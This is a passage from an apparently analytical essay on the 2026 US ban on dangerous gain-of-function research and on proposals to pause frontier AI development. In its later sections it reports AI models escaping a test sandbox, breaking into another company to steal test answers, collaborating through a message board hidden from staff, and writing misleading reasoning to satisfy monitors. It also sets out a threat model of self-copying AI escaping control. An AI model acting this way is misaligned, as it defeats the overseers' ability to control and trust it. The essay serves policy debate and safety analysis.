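- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct

Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". OSTP's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

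The seven outcomes resemble the "experiments of concern" in the 2004 Fink report. Fink's committee wanted institutions to review such work, whereas OSTP forbids federal agencies to fund it. The 2025 order covered only research that sought or achieved one of these outcomes. OSTP added "substantial risk", so its policy also covers research that could well produce a more dangerous organism even if the researchers don't want one.

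The footnote on mirror life is attached to the first outcome, so creating a mirror organism counts as making an agent more harmful. The second part of the test still formally applies, but few reviewers would doubt that a mirror bacterium could meet it. The footnote does not mention mirror ribosomes or other precursors, which scientists disagree about most.

Below the prohibited category OSTP put "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after an independent review.

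| | Dangerous | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Link to one of the seven outcomes | Seeks it, achieves it, or has a substantial risk of achieving it | Could potentially result in it |
| Possible consequences for society | Significant | Significant |
| Federal funding | Prohibited | Allowed if reviewers are satisfied that the work is not of the prohibited kind |

The two definitions differ only in the first row, and OSTP did not define "substantial risk". It did say that research has "the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, and not merely regard it as technically possible. An experiment with a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible would probably count as potentially dangerous, but it is unclear whether it would also count as dangerous.

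The drafting adds to the confusion. Researchers with potentially dangerous projects must write a risk mitigation plan, and OSTP specifies in the definitions that this is not a plan for allowing "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Yet the purpose of the review is to let some potentially dangerous research proceed. In a footnote, OSTP also asks reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the possible harm to society. That is sensible, but it makes the ban less absolute than the policy's opening, where OSTP describes research that nobody should do anywhere or "in any circumstances".

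### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a university biologist wants to know how a mould that spots the leaves of houseplants survives a common garden fungicide. She plans to switch off its genes one at a time and see which losses make it easier to kill. Most changes will weaken the mould, but an occasional one might make it more resistant to the fungicide, and resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes. The mould harms neither people nor crops, so the project should not meet the second part of the test. But related moulds do attack crops, so she cautiously marks the project as potentially dangerous.

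Before applying for funding, a researcher must state her conclusion in writing. She also prepares an initial analysis of risks and benefits with her university's review committee, which must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate.

If the funding agency is interested, it asks her and the committee for a full assessment and a plan to prevent the prohibited result. She might promise to destroy any hardier mould at once. The agency sends the assessment and plan to a single independent review panel for the whole government, which includes microbiologists, biosafety specialists, ethicists and national security officials. The panel should reply within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 if the work is urgent for an emergency response or national security. It would presumably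 recommend funding the mould study, and the agency would make the final decision.

Once the work begins, the university committee checks it at least once a year. If the biologist finds that a result may meet the definition of dangerous research, she must stop immediately and inform her university and the agency within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to "recognize and report" such a result can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. This penalty could apply to someone who honestly misjudged a result as well as to someone who hid it.

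If the biologist had answered at the start that her project was harmless, which was probably true, she would have avoided the panel and several months of delay. Researchers in doubt therefore have a reason to answer no, and OSTP relies on audits to discourage false answers. The review body may check up to 25% of the negative answers each year. This improves on the 2017 framework, under which the expert panel saw only what the funding agencies chose to refer, but there is no minimum. Someone who gave a false answer every year for four years would face at most about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of at least one audit, and the auditors would still have to notice the problem.

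An agency may treat a researcher's violation as the university's own and penalize the university too, which gives universities a strong incentive to be strict. Compliance also becomes a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who knowingly obtain its money by false statements.

The review body is less independent than its name suggests, because the agencies whose projects it reviews will set it up, and it can only make recommendations. It must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, though it may withhold security and commercial information. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years. Officials can use these reviews to change the ban, but the policy sets no condition for lifting it, so the ban continues unless they decide otherwise.

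### The limit to federal money

The prohibition covers only federal funding, and OSTP acknowledged that stopping this research everywhere in the United States would require a new law. Universities that take federal life sciences money must also look for dangerous work funded by others and report it annually. A company with no federal money is "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, and refusing may count against it if it later applies for a federal grant or contract. Separate rules on possessing certain dangerous pathogens and toxins still apply to everyone.

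The 2025 order asked for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, by 1 November 2025. More than eight months after that deadline, OSTP's policy left the subject to a working group. In November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described further regulation and legislation as something the group would explore.

### Lists of agents and judgements about outcomes

Earlier federal rules relied heavily on a limited list of pathogens. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that the new policy, as issued, applies to all biological agents. In August the NIH proposed a similar change to the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar, which would expand them from recombinant DNA to all biohazards (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

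A list is easy to apply because researchers can look up the organism, and two universities will reach the same answer. But a list covers only dangers already recognised. Nobody could have listed the virus that caused Covid before the pandemic, and a newly designed organism will not be on any list either. Under a list, every experiment on a named pathogen is also suspect, including those that could only weaken it.

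A test based on outcomes avoids these faults, but it requires people to predict results that experiments are often meant to discover. This went badly with the tuberculosis grants, where officials looking for any possible link to drug resistance found one in ordinary studies of how resistance works.

Dangerous projects are also rare, so most of the projects that even good reviewers flag will be harmless. Suppose researchers submit 10,000 proposals a year and ten are dangerous. The invented figures in the table show how the result might change if reviewers read the definition more or less broadly.

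| Reading of the definition | Dangerous projects flagged | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Middling | 9 | 1 | 200 |
| Broad | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

On the middle reading, over 95% of the flagged projects are harmless. On the broad reading, the single review body would have to handle about four cases every working day and would have little time to consider each one. Words like "substantial" and "significant" are compatible with all three readings.

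Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has much the same worry. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) includes an extract from *Science* in which he said that the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His view carries weight because he has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade and praised the 2024 policy for being specific.

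The American Society for Microbiology objects mainly that the policy could be too restrictive. ASM (2026) called the definitions broad, the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, and the penalties high. A university that can't tell where the line is, and could lose its funding for crossing it, will probably avoid research anywhere near it. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

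The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, defends the new policy in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective policies. It denies any intention to impede basic research. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), stressed that this was the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, and that it was backed by enforcement. The policy does set a single standard, and one review body for all agencies should produce more consistent decisions than many separate ones. But the standard is hard to call clear. Agencies could still clarify it by publishing worked examples of projects on each side of the line.

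### Guidance still to come

Those examples would belong in the agencies' guidance. The policy gives two different deadlines for issuing it, 17 November 2026 (120 days) in one passage and 16 January 2027 (180 days) in another. The review body was due by 18 October. As of early December, no agency appears to have published its guidance.

The delay matters most to the researchers whose grants the NIH suspended in 2025. Under the order, the suspension was to last at least until the new policy was complete. But the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps projects on hold until the guidance and the review body are both in place. Nothing public suggests that the NIH has since released them, so some tuberculosis projects may have been waiting for well over a year. The new policy has a category that would suit them, for studies that are only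 potentially dangerous, and reviewers could clear these quickly once the review body is in place.

### What the exemption covers

OSTP's policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous organism, even if the idea came from computational work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models and software or using them to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". The government will list these entities, which are certain countries and institutions or individuals abroad. OSTP will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

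The 2014 pause exempted computer modelling too, but computers could do much less biology then. Biological AI models now learn from huge collections of DNA or protein sequences, much as a language model learns from text, and can propose new ones. Researchers have used such models to design complete phages, 16 of which worked in the laboratory (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which researchers had made and tested a new human pathogen designed by AI.

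According to ASBMB, a society of biochemists, the government's biosecurity advisory board had recommended including in silico models in federal oversight. OSTP's policy counts an "information hazard" among the significant negative consequences of research, so it is odd that the policy exempts the research most likely to produce only information.

### The case for regulating at the laboratory

A design on a computer cannot infect anyone unless somebody obtains the DNA, assembles it, and gets a living thing to grow, and many designs fail at that stage. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to AI language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a separate study, novices with such models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. Practical skill therefore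 still seemed to be a barrier, though models have improved considerably since mid-2025 and some researchers think such studies understate the danger.

Rules are also easiest to enforce in laboratories, because a laboratory has an address, a safety committee and suppliers, whereas a calculation can run on almost any computer. A ban on computational work with dangerous potential would be hard to enforce by inspection, and it would cover a large part of modern biology, including much of the research on vaccines and drug resistance.

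The best argument for the exemption is that simulation preserves option value by letting people keep learning about the hazard during a suspension. A virologist who can use a model to predict which changes would make a virus more dangerous may not need to make the virus. Without the exemption, the ban could stop studies that might replace the experiments it prohibits.

### The case that release is the irreversible step

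That argument holds only if the results stay under control. A simulation is reversible while it stays on the laboratory's computer, but once researchers publish a dangerous design, or release a model that can produce such designs, nobody can recall the copies.

The exemption looks even weaker because the policy restricts only federally funded research. Suppose a federally funded team designs an organism and publishes the design, which the policy does not prohibit. The policy stops the team from using its grant to make the organism, which the team doesn't want to do. It may not stop someone who does want to make it, because that person may have private money or live abroad, where the American funding ban doesn't apply.

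Laboratory controls also have to work every time. Suppose 20 people eventually try to make a published design, and safeguards have an independent 95% chance of stopping each attempt. The chance that at least one gets past them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The danger would be smaller than that, because most people who got past the safeguards would still lack the skill to succeed. But it would grow as the techniques became easier, whereas the decision not to release a design has to be made only once.

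The most important of those safeguards is the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA compare each order with a list of sequences known to be dangerous, but AI can design proteins that do a similar job with sequences that look little like any on the list. Chan and colleagues report that researchers who demonstrated this weakness warned those responsible for screening, and that revised methods caught far more of the altered sequences.

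Regulation has been slower. The 2025 order called for a new screening framework by early August 2025, and OSTP missed that deadline too. A federal standard requiring companies to judge sequences by what they do was due to apply from 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that leading technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, have asked for a law mandating screening.

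The exception for entities of concern makes sense only if officials believe that some computational work is dangerous in the wrong hands. But a rule against collaborating with a foreign institution achieves little if the institution can download the finished model. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed restricting American investment in certain foreign biotechnology, including some computational tools (National Law Review, *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*, 2026). Officials evidently think they can define such tools well enough to regulate investment in them.

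Both cases are persuasive because the first is a good reason not to ban computation, while the second is a reason to review what researchers release, which would affect far fewer people. Most computational biology could continue without approval, and researchers would need it only to publish unusually dangerous designs or models. OSTP's policy already has a mild version of this for potentially dangerous laboratory work, where plans can require researchers to alert a journal before submitting a paper. If the idea were extended to computation, someone would still have to decide which designs and models are unusually dangerous, which is hard, and the review would do nothing about models already released.

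### Limits on data and access

Current proposals mostly concern the models, because one model can produce many designs. Some developers leave sensitive data out of training. Evo 2's developers, who trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA, tried to exclude the genomes of viruses that infect people. Another team later restored a modest amount of the missing ability by training the model further on such data. Leaving data out therefore makes misuse harder without preventing it, at least when anyone can download and retrain the model. It also makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses to treat them.

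Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but this works poorly for most biological models because they process biological sequences rather than sentences and have no information about what the user intends. Chan and colleagues conclude that protection has to come mostly from outside the model, and that access control matters most because every other safeguard depends on it. A developer who runs a model on its own computers can check users, keep records and withdraw the service, but loses these controls once it publishes the parameters.

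They describe a range of access from open-weight models, through versions for vetted researchers, to services that users can reach only through the developer. Vetted access could give a vaccine laboratory a more capable model than the general public gets. But it disadvantages researchers without a well-known institution behind them and anyone who wants to check published results independently, and it requires someone to do the vetting. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra, likewise favours several layers of protection that preserve legitimate research, rather than a single barrier.

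Any such system would start after potentially dangerous tools had already been released. One survey that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced, and about 62% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. It found no sign that developers had restricted the riskier tools more than the others. The unilateralist's curse applies here as it did to the influenza laboratories, because the most permissive developer determines what everyone can obtain. Restrictions on specialised models will also matter less as general-purpose AI learns to do the same work.

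A government could still start by asking researchers it funds to have the most capable biological models assessed before releasing them. OSTP's policy does not require this. Its monitoring group could propose such a requirement, but the policy sets no date for the group to meet and gives it no power to stop a release.

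## Proposals to pause AI development, 2023–2026

American policy leaves computational biology almost unrestricted, but since 2023 people have proposed suspending another kind of computation, the training of more capable AI models. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it on thousands of chips and adjusting its parameters to improve its output. Campaigners outside the industry were the first to ask for a pause. By 2026 the developers were still training models but were also asking governments for the means to slow down.

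### From six months to an open-ended prohibition

The first prominent proposal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

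The request was narrow in that companies could go on selling existing models and doing most other research. But its criterion, models more powerful than GPT-4, was vague because the signatories gave no measure of power. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the target as models "larger" than GPT-4, although a better-trained model can be more powerful without being larger.

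It was also unclear what would end the pause. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody knew how to show that a model met that standard, and the signatories did not explain what should happen if the six months ran out before anyone could. Another weakness of a fixed end date is that companies can keep buying chips during the pause and then train a much bigger model as soon as it ends.

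Companies largely ignored the letter, and no government intervened (Axios, *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed it as "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Park, *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development*). One answer to his complaint was to tie a pause to test results instead of a date, as *Coordinated Pausing* proposes for the leading developers. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

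In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second statement, whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that can outperform all humans. They wanted the prohibition to last until there was both broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. In a poll the organisers released with the statement, 64% of 2,000 American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI.

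These conditions resemble those of the 2015 gene editing summit, and they too fail to specify whose agreement would count. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that the signatories had given no details of how a moratorium would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of a petition, but the prohibition still lacks a definition that a regulator could apply.

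### Asking for the means to slow down

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic did not think this had fully happened. But its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, and the length of task that the best models could complete at least half the time was doubling about every four months.

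Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause development of the most capable, or frontier, models. It expected to join a pause if other developers at or near the frontier also stopped and could prove it. It added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it did not propose answers.

The timing of Anthropic's call for a pause made people suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public three days before the call and released two new models five days after it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the company was genuinely calling for a slowdown (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

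On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it.

The statement would not itself stop any AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of pausing later. They appealed to a government partly because rivals who agree among themselves to limit their work may break competition law. Ball had criticised the 2025 statement for lacking a plan. He had since joined OpenAI, and he signed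 this one because he thought it would be negligent not to make a plan.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi reproduces the full text of the open letter from frontier lab employees and supports it. He argues that because the request was modest, people could sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising how it might improve commutes.

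### The companies' own promises to halt

The largest developers had already promised to restrain themselves if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, committed the company to continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "high" or below, the next level being "critical", and to release only models that scored "medium" or below.

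OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the new version, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

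In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a closed test environment through an unknown software flaw and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. Several outside experts told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*) that this appeared to meet the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls.

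They had a reasonable case. A model can reach the cybersecurity threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. It is arguable whether Hugging Face was defended well enough to count. By late July OpenAI had not confirmed that the threshold had been met. It said it had deactivated the unreleased model, which it described as a research prototype never meant for the public. But the framework covers development "irrespective of deployment plans", so it could still apply to the prototype.

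OpenAI applied the threshold to Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra and was pausing any work on the model that did not meet new security controls. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

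OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It had some evidence for this judgment. In simulations based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI had also isolated its test environments and expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored.

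These were real measures, and OpenAI can fairly say it followed its framework, which lets development continue once the safeguards suffice. But OpenAI decided when the threshold applied, what would satisfy it and when the work could resume. The influenza researchers of 2012 had likewise judged their own halt, declaring its aims largely met. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time, because models were reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical in 2023. In early September, little more than a week after the large run restarted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

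Anthropic once made a similar promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safety measures, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its June report instead makes a pause depend on what others do. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and announced no general slowdown. It had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model that its staff used heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was also less confident in this risk assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in its models.

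By November, Mills (2026) had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed part of the training of one recent model to improve security.

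One option under discussion was to restrict future frontier models to internal use, though Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The restriction resembles the line between research and use in embryo editing, but it protects much less here, because the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. A company may also use an internal model to write code and build the next one.

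Pachocki had just proposed a different arrangement. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a hostile account of the companies' warnings, reports that he wanted common limits across the industry, with progress beyond them depending on how well laboratories understand their models' behaviour. That condition for lifting the limits at least concerns the hazard, though somebody would still have to judge whether the understanding was good enough. The same account quotes Amodei's view that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

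### Metzinger's moratorium on artificial suffering

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a moratorium in 2021 to prevent harm to the machines themselves. A conscious AI system might be able to suffer, and since software is easy to copy, a mistake could create suffering on an enormous scale. He wanted a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Researchers would refine the ban as they learned more, and it could end before 2050 or continue afterwards.

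In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues build on his argument. They think the worst outcome would be a society that wrongly believes its AI systems are not conscious, because it would have no reason to treat them well. They also argue that creating conscious AI systems would be hard to reverse, because going back to a world without them might require some form of violence. Heritable gene editing is irreversible for a similar reason.

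Fernandez and colleagues recommend a narrower restriction than Metzinger's. They advise against intentionally building conscious AI, at least until people better understand the promises and dangers. A company that trains a larger language model to sell it is not trying to create consciousness, so it could continue. Metzinger's ban would require the company to stop if it knew that the training risked producing consciousness, but nobody can say whether the training carries that risk, because no reliable test exists. Fernandez and colleagues want research on such tests to continue, which gives a pause some option value. But even a test that works on people and animals might not work on software, and the question could still be unanswered in 2050.

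The table sets his proposal beside the others.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would stop | Criterion | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training the most powerful models | All AI laboratories | More powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, with safety protocols in place |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | AI that outperforms all humans | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public support |
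| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development, in part or entirely | Leading developers in several countries, if each can verify the others' compliance | Not specified | Not specified |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Left for later | Left for later |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 version | Development without adequate safeguards | OpenAI | Critical threshold | OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards suffice |
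| Metzinger, 2021 | Research that aims at or knowingly risks artificial consciousness | Everyone | Risk of consciousness, and so of suffering | 2050, or earlier or later depending on the evidence |

### Why loss of control might be permanent

Most of the other proposals rest on the fear that people could permanently lose control of AI systems. The argument starts from how developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. A more capable model is better at finding unintended ways to pass them, including getting around safety restrictions. A researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) said that his field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and no reliable way to align them.

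Developers can correct bad behaviour if they notice it, and many rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. But Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes omit their real reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies the monitors. If models become more capable than the people and software checking them, the checks may miss bad behaviour.

The last step would make the loss irreversible. A system that could copy itself to other computers and earn money to pay for them would no longer depend on its developer, who could not switch it off by closing a data centre. Ball has described agents of this kind as a realistic prospect. If AI systems were also doing the research on their successors, people might have little time to intervene after the first clear sign of trouble.

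The July break-in supports the early steps of this argument better than the last step, because people lost control of the models but then regained it. The models carried out an attack that nobody had asked for. OpenAI staff later explained that the company's agents had been collaborating for months by leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests.

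The likelihood of irreversible harm from AI remains a matter of opinion. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. At 10%, and ignoring any chance to learn more, going ahead has a positive expected value only if the loss is less than nine times the benefit. Few people would say human extinction meets that condition. But his estimate covers the whole industry over ten years. A single company deciding whether to stop has to consider how much its own pause would reduce the risk, which may be very little.

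A pause is also useful only if researchers can learn something during it. One person quoted by thezvi used to think a delay was pointless, because a year's pause in 2019, when GPT-2 was new and models were far weaker, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents now speed up the best safety researchers. In an experiment at Anthropic, agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. If such work continued while training stopped, researchers might now learn a good deal in six months. Some dangers may appear only in models that nobody has trained yet, as Charlier's argument would suggest, but smaller runs, like those OpenAI used to test its safeguards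 in August, can reveal others.

### Objections and replies

A pause would delay the benefits of the next models. In 2026 that is a substantial loss, since unreleased models have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and hundreds of other mathematical results, and similar abilities could speed up medicine. The usual reply is that most proposals leave existing models in use. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities stayed at their June 2026 level, partly because society has barely begun to use what it has. In cybersecurity, for example, one of its models found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks, and the limit was how fast people could repair them. This reply is stronger for a short pause than a long one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which favours restraint, accepts that the trade-offs could count against a particular pause even while considerable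 risk remains.

American officials' most common objection is that rivals would continue. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position similarly, as a game in which each does better by continuing even though all would be safer if they stopped together.

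Whether it really is that game depends on how much each company cares about a catastrophe. Take two companies competing for a lead worth 100. If both continue, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50. If only one continues, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both pause, the delay reduces each one's prospects to 45. Let the chance of catastrophe be 10% if both continue, 8% if one does and 2% if neither does, and let L be the loss that a company attaches to a catastrophe. When its rival pauses, a company gets

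100 − 0.08L by continuing, and 45 − 0.02L by pausing,

so pausing is better if L is above about 920. When its rival continues, it gets 50 − 0.10L by continuing and −0.08L by pausing, so pausing is better only if L is above 2,500.

| Loss the company attaches to a catastrophe (L) | Best choice if the rival continues | Best choice if the rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 920 | Continue | Continue |
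| About 920 to 2,500 | Continue | Pause |
| Above 2,500 | Pause | Pause |

The figures are invented, but the three rows match positions people hold. A company that counts only its own money cannot lose much more than the value of the lead, so it belongs in the top row. It would cheat on an agreement unless the penalty were large, even though both companies would usually do better if both paused. Anthropic's stated position fits the middle row, where proof that the others have stopped is enough. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had the bottom row in mind when he wrote of the July signatories, "They could just stop" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

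Sinofsky's challenge is a fair one to put to people who say that human survival is at stake. Anthropic answers that a pause by one company would mostly change who leads. That is plausible if a rival is weeks behind and no more careful, but weaker if the leader's own models are the most dangerous, because its pause would then remove the most immediate hazard. OpenAI's partial halt in August also showed that a company can stop some training for weeks and still release a leading model soon afterwards.

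The reply to Bessent is that China would be no safer from an uncontrolled AI system than the United States, so both have a reason to agree. Ball thinks an agreement could begin with just those two countries. Bessent's premise that China would refuse is untested, because the United States has not offered an agreement. But an agreement would have to hold despite each side's suspicion that the other was training in secret, and Anthropic concedes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

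Some critics also worry about the power that a pause would give to whoever enforces it. To halt AI development everywhere, an enforcer would need to inspect data centres worldwide, and some critics of the July statement called even preparing for this a step towards international tyranny. Others suspect the companies of wanting to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to suppress cheaper open-source models.

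Part of this criticism concerns motives, and O'Callahan (2026), who signed the statement, rejects that part. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, he says he believes that everyone he knows who signed was sincere. That may be true, but the freeze would protect the leaders just as well. Enforcement can also be arbitrary. In the two months before the statement, the American government used export controls, with few published rules, to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. A better reply to the criticism is that an unrestrained race also concentrates power, in whichever company or government wins, so the two kinds of concentration should be compared. Rules fixed in advance and a condition for lifting the freeze that outsiders can check would reduce the danger from the enforcer, but none of the proposals so far includes both.

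Some critics doubt the risk itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in June that Anthropic's evidence showed faster programming under human supervision, not AI improving itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack the understanding of the physical world that general intelligence requires. Marcus's point has some support. Anthropic tested how well its models chose the next step in real research sessions. Its best model chose better than the human researcher 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but judges preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time when the researcher had already chosen well.

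Events since June have weakened the claim that the models are merely good programming tools. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, and the mathematical proofs came from models that reason well about subjects other than software. None of this shows that a model can yet run the whole process of building its successor, or that people would lose control if it did. By the first section's argument, though, such doubt can be a reason for a pause as well as against one, if somebody uses the time to reduce it.

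### How far the comparison with biology holds

Supporters of a pause have often pointed to biology. The 2023 letter gave human cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples of society stopping something dangerous. These examples are uneven, since gain-of-function research resumed after its pause, one scientist defied the consensus on germline modification, and people gave up eugenics because it was wrong rather than to wait for more evidence. In October 2026, Fountain asked in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* whether AI leaders could follow the gene editors' example, and described the difficulty as a collective action problem. On the other side, Rahul Matthan argued that AI meets none of the conditions that have made restraint on mirror life possible.

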